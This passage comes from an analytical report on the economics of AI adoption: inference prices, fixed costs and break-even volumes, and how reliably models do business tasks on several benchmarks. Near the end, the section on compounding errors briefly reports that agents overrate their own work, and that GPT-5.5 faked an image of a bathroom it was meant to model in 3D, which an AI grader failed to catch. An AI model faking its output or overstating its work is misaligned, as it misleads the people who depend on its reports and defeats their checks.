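| Claude Fable 5.2 (frontier) | $8.00 | $40.00 | 2.2 cents | 64 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (mid-tier, July 2026) | $3.00 | $15.00 | 0.8 cents | 24 cents |
| Open-weight model (estimate) | $0.57 | $2.85 | 0.15 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.03 cents | 0.8 cents |

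Reading one document from the insurer's archive with GPT-4 would have cost about 10 cents in March 2023, twice what the label was worth. At today's prices, Fable does it for about 2 cents, and Haiku could read all million documents for less than $300. So a few years ago, inference prices did prevent this kind of work. If an insurer's archive of ordinary letters is still unsorted today, the reason is more likely the project's fixed cost, doubts about the labels, or a lack of need for them. Price can still be the obstacle for much longer material. A 60,000-word claim file costs about 64 cents to read with Fable, though less than a cent with Haiku.

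### Why bills rise while prices fall

In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, Watkins (2026) compares AI pricing to the model years of cars. Last year's capabilities become cheap, but the newest stay expensive, and firms keep moving to the newest. Costa adds that agents use roughly seven times as many tokens as a single prompt. If the price per token halves while a firm replaces single prompts with agents, each task costs about three and a half times as much as before.

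Long records of earlier steps cause much of this growth. The 50-step run in the first section sent about 1.3 million input tokens. A 100-step run would send about 5 million, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the input. Some vendors also charge a higher rate for long prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, costs twice as much per token once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens.

Caching can offset a large part of this. The vendor stores the beginning of a prompt that it has already processed, and charges about a tenth of the normal price when the same text comes again. If h is the share of input tokens that come from the cache, the average price of an input token is

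p × (1 − 0.9h)

At Sonnet 5's price, the input tokens for the 50-step run cost $3.83 without a cache and $0.73 if 90 percent of them are read from one. Two firms that use the same model for the same job can therefore pay very different amounts. Changing even one word near the start of a prompt, such as the time of day, can prevent the text after it from being read from the cache. According to the price-index post, only about one in five of the products it tracks offers caching.

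Failed attempts and difficult cases also raise the bill. Costa cites an experiment with 2025 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching and using tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cost-of-pass was more than six times as high on the hardest questions as on the easiest. A firm that budgets from a few simple trial cases will therefore underestimate its bill. Costa reports that most firms surveyed have overspent on AI.

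The fastest growth is at technology companies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. This figure, like the computing costs of Catanzaro's team at Nvidia, is a poor guide to what a wholesaler would pay to process invoices.

### The Harness Effect

The software that runs an agent, called a harness, controls what goes into each prompt, which tools the model can use and when to retry a failed step. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) measured how much the harness affects the cost of a task in *The Harness Effect*. They gave 22 business tasks to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and two Chinese open-weight models. The tasks included answering questions about contracts, looking up rules in Medicare documents and writing research summaries. Each model did every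 task with two harnesses, while the prompts, grading and price list stayed the same.

The older harness sent about 49 kilobytes of standing instructions with every step and cut text from the middle of the record when it grew too long. The newer one puts unchanging text at the start of the prompt so that it can be reused from the cache. It also summarises old steps, moves long search results into files, and uses no tokens while it waits for a person's approval.

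With the new harness, the average cost of a task fell from 21 to 12 cents, and the average number of tokens from 14,200 to 8,800. Every model became at least a third cheaper to use. Changing the harness saved 41 percent on average, slightly more than the 36 percent saved by switching from the most expensive model to the cheapest under the old harness. The share of tasks completed went from 78 to 81 percent, which Ali and colleagues treat as no change because the sample is small. They calculate that a million agent tasks a month would cost a company $210,000 with the old harness and $120,000 with the new one.

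All the researchers work for Writer, which makes the new harness and one of the six models. The old harness was also Writer's, so the experiment shows how much the company improved its product. A customer with a better starting point would save less. The researchers ran the old version only once, and language models did the grading. The dollar figures are also hard to reconcile with the token counts. At 21 cents for 14,200 tokens, the average price is about $15 per million, which is Sonnet 5's price for output tokens alone, although Ali and colleagues say most of an agent's tokens are cheaper input. The 38 percent cut in tokens is better evidence than the dollar amounts because it doesn't depend on prices.

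The new harness also had one bad result that the average doesn't show. On the research summaries, it reduced the cost from 61 to 33 cents, but the completion score dropped from 80 to 60 percent. If those scores are success rates and the firm repeats failed attempts, the new harness is cheaper only while a check costs less than about 51 cents. A research summary takes longer than a minute to check, so for this task the firm would do better to keep the old harness and pay for the extra tokens.

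The savings are also small compared with the cost of supervision. If clerks paid $30 an hour spent one minute checking each of the million tasks, the firm would pay them $500,000 a month, more than twice the larger inference bill. A better harness matters most to firms that can let their agents work with little checking.

### Does better reasoning carry a lasting cost?

If better performance always required more tokens, falling token prices might never make the performance firms want affordable. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives reasons to expect something like this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. It makes the model better at reasoning and also lets it make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord compared Claude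 3.7 Sonnet with the model it was probably built from and found that most of the improvement came from the longer reasoning, which used about 30 times as many tokens.

Ord compared two ways of using more computing power, based on charts that OpenAI published for o1. Using 100 times as much computing for inference, when the model answers questions, raised its accuracy on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from about 33 to 66 percent. In both cases, each tenfold increase added a roughly constant number of percentage points, but reinforcement learning added only about half as many. Matching the gain from 100 times more computing for inference would therefore take about 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning.

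Early increases in reinforcement learning cost developers very little because it was a tiny part of the total training bill. Ord estimated in November 2025 that it was close to matching the cost of the rest of training, and that another tenfold increase from that point would multiply the whole bill by 5.5. Developers would then have to get most further gains from longer reasoning. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but someone has to pay for longer reasoning each time the model is used, so Ord concludes that reasoning costs "can't be made up in volume". In a related essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether agents are managing longer tasks only at a steeply rising cost.

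Epoch AI accepts much of this in its February 2026 reply. It agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, that reinforcement learning helps largely by making long outputs useful, and that customers can't avoid paying for those outputs at first. But it disputes that the cost lasts, because developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning (distillation) and can teach models to reason more briefly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 percent of a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three in eight months, equivalent to about five a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten a year. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it would cost $500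 two years later.

Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000, because Ord had to read it off a few points on charts with unnumbered axes, and because developers have probably found more efficient training methods since then. But it acknowledges that distilled models seem more brittle and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. If the firm with the invoices switched to a free model that matched the old one on benchmarks but failed on seven more invoices in every hundred, the clerk's extra work would cost an average of 21 cents an invoice, more than the 20 cents saved on inference.

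The two arguments are compatible, because Ord mainly describes the best performance available at any time, while Epoch AI describes the price of performance that already exists. Most routine business work doesn't need the best model for long. Once a model can reliably read an insurer's letters, the insurer can keep that level of performance and wait for it to get cheaper. Ord's argument applies more to work that no model yet does well enough, such as preparing a complicated claim from start to finish. The first model that can do it may be expensive, and its price will then matter for a year or two.

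For long tasks, reliability may limit agents more than price does, even in the short run. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) combines inference costs with Ord's model, in which an agent's chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and so on, and each attempt costs 1/32 as much as paying a person to do the same work. On five-hour tasks, the agent succeeds once in 32 attempts on average, so each success costs as much as paying the person. Halving the price of inference would raise this break-even point from five hours to six. If the agent instead succeeded on half of two-hour tasks, the break-even point would be ten hours at the original price.

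The calculation overstates the cost of using agents in one respect, because it assumes that an agent starts over after every failure. A firm that divides a claim into stages and checks each one loses only the stage that went wrong. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of finding the one good result among 32, which at five hours would be far more than the cost of the tokens.

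## Why fixed costs keep small users out

In the invoice example, AI saves $2.00 an invoice. Before it saves anything, though, someone has to connect the model to the accounting software, clean up the supplier records, test the system on old invoices and train the clerk. Someone also has to repair the connection whenever the software or the model changes. Suppose all this costs $60,000 a year, with the initial work spread over the system's life. The firm then needs 30,000 invoices a year before it gains anything. This is the break-even volume, which follows from the adoption condition in the first section:

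N* = F / (v − c)

Processing 30,000 invoices by hand at six minutes each takes 3,000 hours, the work of about one and a half full-time clerks. A firm with 5,000 invoices would spend $60,000 to save $10,000.

If inference were free, the saving would rise to $2.20 an invoice, but the break-even volume would fall only to about 27,300 invoices. The table also includes the case files from the first section, where a finished file is worth $10 and costs $6.25 with AI, and fixed costs are $20,000 a year.

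| Change, everything else unchanged | Invoices needed per year | Case files needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 5,300 |
| Free inference | 27,300 | 2,300 |
| Success rate raised to 95 percent | 27,900 | 4,200 |
| Fixed cost halved | 15,000 | 2,700 |

Halving the fixed cost always halves the break-even volume. Making inference free reduces that volume by more than half for the case files, but it brings a small firm with ordinary paperwork almost no closer to adoption.

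### The bakery and the 23 percent

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made the first full estimate of how much work fixed costs keep AI from doing across an economy. They studied computer vision, software that recognises what an image shows, because its costs are better understood than those of other kinds of AI. They picked 420 tasks by hand, such as checking products for defects and interpreting medical scans, from a US government database of occupations.

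The accuracy a system would need came from a survey of people who knew each job, with about nine answers per task. It was the level below which an employer would consider a worker unfit for the job. The labour saving was five years of wages and benefits for everyone at the firm who does the task, multiplied by the task's share of their duties.

The system has three costs: training data, engineers and running the finished system. The firm starts from an existing vision model and trains it further on its own labelled images (fine-tuning). In the equation used, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many images. Engineers cost $1,765,000 for the initial project and $242,840 a year for maintenance. Running the finished system costs at most 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaces, a deliberately high estimate that is still far below an hourly wage.

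Their example is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking whether ingredients have gone bad. A camera and a trained model could do the checking, but would save the bakery only about $14,000 a year. Maintenance alone would cost 17 times that. A bakery paying the same wages would need about 220 bakers to recover the engineering costs over five years, not counting the cost of images.

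Most American firms are in the bakery's position. Vision tasks account for 1.6 percent of pay in non-farm businesses, and firms could profitably automate only 23 percent of that, or 0.4 percent of all pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9 percent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

Svanberg and colleagues then varied their assumptions one at a time. Changing the price of computing between 10 cents and a dollar an hour made little difference. Engineering costs, data costs and required accuracy mattered more, but no single change to a cost assumption raised the share above 33 percent. The share reached 49 percent in a "bare-bones" scenario with free data, free computing and a small engineering team. About half of this work is spread too thinly across firms to cover the cost of even a few engineers.

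The engineering figures are the weakest part of the estimate. The study applies them to all 420 tasks, but they come from one IBM project that used deep learning to forecast demand, which isn't a vision task. The general result is more reliable than the exact percentage, because the share worth automating changes slowly even when costs change a lot.

### How much accuracy a firm should buy

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm could use either a system as good as its workers or no system. Four of the five researchers studied the same 420 tasks again in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (March 2026), with Wensu Li as lead author. In this paper, a firm can also buy a less accurate system and leave the rest of the work to people.

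Li and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 3,778 people familiar with the occupations. Respondents estimated how often a typical employee gets the task wrong and how often someone guessing blindfolded would. A language model, GPT-4o, estimated how many separate judgements each task involves and how many categories each judgement has, and five researchers checked its answers. A truck driver inspecting a vehicle, for example, makes up to 20 judgements with two categories each, "working" and "not working". A zoologist identifying an animal makes one judgement with up to 500 categories.

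To measure the cost of accuracy, the researchers fine-tuned an image model under 80 combinations of training data, model size and number of categories, and recorded its errors during training. Adding more of any input reduced the errors, but each addition helped less. Getting close to a worker's accuracy is therefore far more expensive than reaching a lower but still useful level.

They then had to convert accuracy into working time. Their measure is entropy, the amount of uncertainty left about the right answer. Suppose a warehouse worker has to identify a returned part that could equally well be any of 16 types. Each yes-or-no question can halve the possibilities, so the worker needs four questions. A model that reliably narrows the choice to two types leaves one question, and so saves three-quarters of the work. In general,

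share of time saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the model's answer, and H_req is the uncertainty left after a typical worker's answer. In the warehouse, these are 4, 1 and 0. If the model does at least as well as the worker, the share is 1, which the researchers call full automation.

The evidence for this formula comes mainly from psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose as uncertainty rose. The formula probably overstates the savings in real work, because the warehouse worker still has to pick up the part and look at it, and because it includes no time for noticing that the right type is missing from the model's shortlist.

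The researchers used these pieces to compare a small system with one that had four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large. The larger system raised the time saved from 80 to 91 percent for a judgement with two categories, and from 35 to 75 percent for one with 500. A firm should keep paying for accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves, and it may reach that point early for simple judgements.

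At the scale of a single firm, 10.8 percent of the pay for vision work was worth automating. Full automation made up 2.4 points of this and partial automation 8.4 points. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, since nearly all firms are small. When one system served every firm in a narrowly defined industry, the share jumped to 96.7 percent, and with one system for the whole country it was 99.6 percent. (Svanberg and colleagues had found 88 percent for the whole country.)

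Sharing a system also changes how far automation goes. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* (2026) reports that Martin Fleming, one of the researchers, told a conference that full automation is limited to a fairly small number of tasks and that partial automation is pervasive. That describes the results for single firms, but with one system for the whole country, full automation covers 95.8 percent of the pay for vision work and partial automation almost disappears. This happens because a developer pays for most of the accuracy once, when it collects the data and trains the model. Accuracy is therefore largely a fixed cost too, and a single firm has too little work to spread that cost over, so it settles for a mediocre system.

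### Why the two estimates differ

Li and colleagues don't explain the drop from 23 to 11 percent, but their assumptions differ from the earlier ones in several ways that would produce it. The drop doesn't mean that vision systems became less attractive between 2024 and 2026.

Li and colleagues count smaller savings than Svanberg and colleagues did, because they credit a system only with the visual part of a task instead of the whole task. If a truck driver listens to the engine during an inspection, for example, the employer still has to pay for the listening. Li and colleagues also require more accuracy, since the system has to match a typical worker instead of a barely acceptable one.

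Their systems cost more as well. They raise the IBM engineering figures by about a fifth for wage growth, to $2.14 million for the initial project and $295,000 a year. They budget for 1,000 rounds of experimental training before launch, while Svanberg and colleagues budgeted for one. They also budget for new data six times a year instead of once. A task with several judgements needs a separate model for each one.

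Other changes work in the opposite direction. Partial automation gives firms a new option, and wage data that are two years newer put labour costs higher. Without a breakdown, nobody can say how much each change contributed. Both percentages come from a model, and they suggest that most of this work is not worth automating firm by firm, but that sharing could change that.

### Models bought by the token

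A firm that wants a vision system of this kind has to build it, whereas it can use a ready-made language model and pay by the token. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each spread the cost of one model over millions of users, much as the shared system in the vision studies spreads its cost. A clerk can often explain a task to a language model in a paragraph, while a vision system would need thousands of labelled images. Language models also transfer better from one context to another, as Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge, and most firms already have plenty of text.

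The 11 and 23 percent figures therefore don't apply to language models, and the true share for text work is probably much higher. But firms still need to do the engineering. Both vision studies already assumed that the firm could get a general model for free, and the millions were for adapting it. With a language model, the firm still has to connect its own software and prepare its data, for instance by merging three spellings of the same supplier's name. It has to test the system before launch and again whenever the vendor retires a model. Compliance adds work, such as recording who approved each payment and where customers' data went.

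The bare-bones scenario gives a rough cost estimate because it assumes a small team and no spending on data or computing. The team costs $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year, or about $159,000 a year over five years. At that cost, the firm would need to process about 80,000 invoices a year to break even, or about 316,000 with the full IBM figures.

Small firms can avoid most of this fixed cost by giving staff a chatbot subscription. Suppose the clerk pastes each invoice into a chatbot and copies the result back, which takes two extra minutes and costs $1.00. The saving drops from $2.00 to $1.00 an invoice, but subscription and training cost only $2,000 a year. The firm breaks even at 2,000 invoices a year. With 10,000 invoices it would gain $8,000 a year, whereas the connected system would lose $40,000. The connected system is better only above 58,000 invoices a year.

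Fixed costs keep small firms from using language models inside their own software, where most of the saving is. These firms can still use the models outside that software, but this takes up more of a clerk's time.

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a fixed cost a language model can support. It models security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks. The work is technical but, much like claims handling, consists largely of reading, sorting and writing up cases. The paper assumes that a correct answer saves the analyst a quarter of the time, and that after a wrong one the analyst loses the time spent on the attempt and must redo the whole task.

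With a model that is right 92 percent of the time, these assumptions imply a saving of about 17 percent of labour costs. Token costs, at $3 and $15 per million, reduce that saving by only about two percentage points. For at least an 80 percent chance of profit, one-off costs spread over three years must stay below roughly 10 percent of labour costs, even with little uncertainty about the other figures. If the model needs none of the analysts' time, the limit rises to between 80 and 90 percent. A more capable model can therefore make a fixed cost affordable by saving more on every case.

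When one-off costs are counted in dollars, an organisation with more alerts can afford to spend more on connecting a model. Casoria and colleagues conclude that the number of alerts hardly matters when the model is bought by the token, because they express one-off costs as a share of labour costs. Their large centre receives 1,000 alerts a day and spends about $1.8 million a year on the analysts' work, so it could afford about $530,000 in one-off costs over three years. The median organisation receives about 100 alerts a day and could afford about $53,000. If connecting the model costs $200,000 at either one, only the large centre should do it. The researchers did not measure this cost, which they describe as hard to estimate and very different from company to company.

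The cost may also rise with the size of the firm. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, assumes that the cost of adoption has a fixed part, such as licences and initial set-up, a part that grows with the bank's assets, and a part that grows with its complexity. Large banks have accumulated incompatible systems through decades of mergers, and a model has to work with all of them. The assumption is plausible, and if it holds, a small firm with one modern accounting package may face a much smaller bill than $60,000. Size still seems to help overall, since *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that larger American public companies are more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise.

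### When a firm has to run its own model

Some firms can't send their data to an outside vendor because of privacy rules or customer contracts, so they have to run an open-weight model on hardware they buy or rent. Inference then becomes largely a fixed cost as well. In the security model, the most accurate open-weight model needs at least five graphics processors at $8 an hour each. These cost $960 a day even if very few alerts arrive, and the cost rises in steps once alerts exceed what five processors can handle. Five are enough for 1,000 alerts a day, but they cost about a fifth as much as the large centre's labour, which is more than the open-weight model saves.

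*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) is more optimistic, estimating that an organisation using 10 to 50 million tokens a month recovers the cost of its own hardware in 3.8 to 34 months, depending on which vendor it would otherwise pay. Prices have since fallen, and the estimate no longer holds for the cheapest models. At Haiku 5.5's prices, 50 million tokens cost at most $25, so a firm using that many a month would need a reason other than saving money to buy a server.

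Sharing processors also lowers the cost per user. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares the cost of serving one software developer on four high-end processors. It was $10,752 when the developer had the processors alone and $2,560 when others shared them. The same work pattern cost $8,785 with Anthropic's API, but this is a loose comparison because the API set-up processed about 17 times as many tokens. A large firm can keep its own processors busy, but a small firm usually can't. If privacy rules also prevent the small firm from using an outside vendor, the vendor's cheaper tokens don't help it.

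### Vendors that serve a whole industry

A company that sells the same invoice system to many wholesalers can divide the cost of developing it among them. If S is the yearly cost that customers share, M is the number of customers and L is the yearly cost that each customer has to bear alone, the break-even volume becomes

N* = (S / M + L) / (v − c)

Suppose $50,000 of the original $60,000 pays for things every wholesaler needs, and $10,000 for connecting and testing the system at one firm. If a vendor splits the shared part among 100 customers, it falls to $500 each, and each firm's break-even volume drops from 30,000 invoices to 5,250. With 10,000 customers, the break-even volume is still about 5,000, because the $10,000 cost of connecting and testing the system at each firm stays the same.

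Both vision studies leave L out. When they assume that one system serves a whole industry, they count the engineering team once and add nothing for connecting each firm. The 96.7 percent is therefore an upper limit on what sharing could achieve, and the true share could be far lower in industries with thousands of small firms.

Svanberg and colleagues doubt that vendors will get near that limit soon. One reason is that a task with the same name can differ between firms. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not work for finding cancer in ultrasound images. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs, and no outside company would have had the photographs to train a system on. Firms that have useful data may refuse to share it with a vendor that also serves their competitors.

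Vendors also spend money finding customers. Svanberg and colleagues cite a 20 percent success rate for sales attempts in business software. If each attempt costs the vendor $2,000, a new customer costs $10,000 to win, or $2,000 a year over five years. Adding that to the invoice example raises the break-even volume from 5,250 to 6,250 invoices. In Svanberg and colleagues' simulations, much of the vision work became worth automating within a decade if the reach of shared systems grew by 20 percent a year, but this took decades at 5 percent a year.

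A vendor with no serious competitor can also keep most of the saving for itself. If it charges $1.50 an invoice on top of the customer's other costs, the customer saves only 50 cents an invoice. The customer then needs 20,000 invoices to cover $10,000 of its own fixed costs, which is close to the number it needed at first.

These obstacles are smallest for standard work, especially when the customer already uses the vendor's software. A company that sells accounting packages already has customers and a connection to their books, so it can add invoice processing at little extra cost to either side. A wholesaler with 3,000 invoices might then find AI worthwhile. Li and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI services built for particular industries were generally not yet available. As these services appear, fixed costs should matter less for invoices, payroll questions and other work that varies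 little between firms. Fixed costs will still keep small firms from using AI for tasks that depend on their own products, records or rules, because no other customers share those costs.

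## How reliably models do routine business work

An invoice system becomes affordable when thousands of firms share it, but each firm still has to deal with the model's errors. The claim that token prices hold firms back assumes that today's models already do routine work acceptably. The broadest test of that assumption comes from MIT FutureTech, the research group Neil Thompson directs.

### Six thousand tasks graded by experienced workers

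*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) began with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. GPT-4 selected the 63 percent on which a language model might save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in up to 700 words.

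The graders had worked in the occupation for at least six months. Each confirmed that an example was realistic and then graded five answers, without being told that AI had written them. The scale ran from 1, for an answer that someone would have to redo from scratch, to 9, for one better than an average worker's. A 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient and a manager would accept it without edits. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43 percent of their initial data, for reasons such as failed attention checks. The final data contained 60,845 gradings of 6,648 tasks.

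Across all models, 60 percent of the answers scored at least 7, half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. About two-thirds of the most capable models' answers scored at least 7, which is the share that Thompson and Saccocio cite. Even the best models of 2025 reached an 80 percent success rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

On tasks that take about an hour and a half, the best available models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose at a similar pace on short and long tasks, which Mertens and colleagues call a "rising tide", as opposed to a "crashing wave" in which models would suddenly master work they used to fail. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task. If that continued, the best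 models at the end of 2026 would succeed on about 80 percent of the 90-minute tasks, and success rates for most tasks would reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030. The researchers regard this projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

The price of a given level of performance falls much faster than the failure rate. Even at the slowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the price would fall more than fiftyfold in the two and a half years or so that failures take to halve.

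The success rates may overstate how well models would do in real offices. The models received all the relevant information in one prompt, whereas a clerk has to find it by opening files or asking customers questions. Graders may also miss a wrong figure in a fluent answer. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, quotes Mertens as warning that the rates don't show what share of tasks firms can or should automate today.

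### Tests against professionals' work

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, compares models with professionals in 44 occupations across nine sectors, including inventory clerks, production supervisors and compliance officers. Its tasks take an expert seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field grades each task by looking at two unlabelled documents, spreadsheets or presentations, one by a model and one by a person, and picking the better one or declaring a tie.

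When OpenAI launched the benchmark in 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons on 220 tasks, according to Gizmodo. In a later round, the top model reached about 74 percent. These figures don't measure how often a model produces work a firm can use, since a document that loses a comparison may still be useful and one that wins may contain errors.

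Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives newer results for the same tasks, but it compares models only with each other, on a rating scale like the one used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, against 1600 for the reference model, which is from DeepSeek. By the usual chess formula, graders would prefer Opus 5.5 to the DeepSeek model about 82 percent of the time. Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 are both within the margin of error of Opus 5.5, so a firm gains nothing measurable on this kind of work by choosing Anthropic's most expensive model.

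Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a harder test that uses whole projects. It consists of 240 jobs that freelancers had completed for pay, with a median length of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures.

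This is much faster progress than the rising-tide study forecasts, but the work is very different. Most of the projects involve work such as 3D models, architecture, animation and audio, and the index excludes customer service. Even at launch, the few successes included report writing and data retrieval. The 41.3 percent is therefore only indirect evidence that models can handle an insurer's letters, and the earlier 2.5 percent was not good evidence that they couldn't.

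The index shows how capability lowers cost. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If the model had used the whole budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 the average freelancer charged. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3 percent, each accepted project would cost $363. Neither figure includes the cost of checking which projects are acceptable.

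Several other tests from autumn 2026 are closer to office work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks from banking, law and consulting, which agents carry out in ordinary office programs. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer through its screen, as it would to fill in forms or update customer records. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results on two legal benchmarks.

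| Test | Best or reported model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents (banking, law, consulting) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| Epoch AI's own work | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Legal Research Bench | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.7% |

The scores differ so much partly because the tests count success differently. The 65 percent is the average share of a grading scheme that the models satisfied, so a model could earn it without finishing any task properly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a verdict of "not yet" for all six models and 11 tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November, and again none met the standard that the institute sets for employees. In its version of the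 Harvey test, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that meets every criterion but contains a material fabrication, and a law firm's client would probably judge such work the same way.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such benchmarks, including *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index. They judged the tasks too well defined and self-contained for even a perfect score to show that AI could do a whole job.

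### Predictable and scattered failures

Thompson and Saccocio point out that a model with a two-thirds success rate might do some tasks well every time and others badly, or it might succeed at any given task only some of the time. In the first case, a firm can avoid the failures by not giving the model the tasks it does badly, but in the second it has to check all of the model's work.

Knowing where a model fails can save a firm money even if the model becomes no more accurate. In the invoice example, the model got 90 percent of invoices right, and processing each invoice cost $1.00, including 50 cents for the clerk's check. Suppose all the failures come from suppliers who send handwritten invoices. The firm can send those invoices straight to the clerk and let the model process the rest unchecked, which reduces the average cost to 48 cents.

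Firms can find such patterns by testing a model on old cases, one type at a time. A firm needs about 300 correct results in a row to be 95 percent confident that a model fails on fewer than one in a hundred invoices of a given layout. The firm should also repeat the test whenever the vendor replaces the model.

The rising-tide study doesn't show how much of the failure was predictable, because each model answered each example only once. In its results, neither the occupation nor the length of a task helps much in predicting failure. Average success ranged only from 50 percent for legal tasks to 69 percent for installation, maintenance and repair, and it was only about seven percentage points lower on tasks that take ten times as long. A rising tide may give workers time to adjust, but it makes supervision harder for their employers. If success fell sharply with task length, as in a crashing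 wave, a firm could leave short tasks to the model unchecked and keep the long ones for staff.

Failures seem to follow more regular patterns within narrower types of work. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, no model solved certain software problems, which suggests that at least some failures come from the problem itself and would recur. A wholesaler that handles thousands of similar documents can look for such patterns far more easily than a consultancy whose every project is different.

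### How errors compound

Many business processes consist of steps that depend on one another. Suppose an insurer's agent needs ten steps to settle a small claim, from opening the file to sending the payment letter. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that the whole claim is right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To get 95 percent of claims right, the agent would need to succeed at 99.5 percent of the steps.

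Detecting errors changes this a great deal. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims, assuming that a check catches 80 percent of the faults it looks for. Staff then redo the faulty step correctly, or all ten steps if the fault is found only at the end.

| When the work is checked | Checks | Steps redone | Wrong claims that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 401 |
| Once, at the end | 1,000 | 3,210 | 80 |
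| After every step | 10,000 | 400 | 96 |
| After every step and at the end | 11,000 | 1,165 | 19 |

Checking every step saves most of the rework, but it takes ten times as many checks as checking only at the end. It also lets slightly more wrong claims through, because a claim with two faults comes out right only if the checks catch both. It makes sense mainly when ordinary software can do the checking, for example by confirming that the policy number exists or that the payment equals the sum of the approved items. With such checks, an agent that is right 95 percent of the time can be more useful than one that is right 98 percent of the time but whose steps nobody can verify.

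Using another model as the checker is cheaper than using staff, but less dependable. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work and that results improved when a separate critic reviewed it. But an AI judge doing the final grading accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. At least about two-thirds of the projects the judge passed should therefore have failed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. Catching this required opening the 3D model, and the judge couldn't reliably operate the software.

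Assuming that errors are independent is too pessimistic for some work. If a ten-hour task were ten one-hour tasks in a row, each with a 60 percent chance of success, models would complete it less than one percent of the time. In the rising-tide study, the success rate fell only from about 60 to 53 percent, and in the Remote Labor Index it didn't fall with length at all. A report that takes a person longer to write doesn't necessarily contain more steps at which one mistake ruins the result.

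Mertens and colleagues contrast their result with tests of research and software tasks by the evaluation group METR, where the same tenfold increase in task length would reduce a 60 percent success rate to about 34 percent. They suspect the tasks explain the difference, since a program often either works or doesn't. Claims processing resembles both kinds of work, because a slightly clumsy letter does no harm but a wrong policy number at step two makes every later step wrong.

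### Whether capability is still the limit

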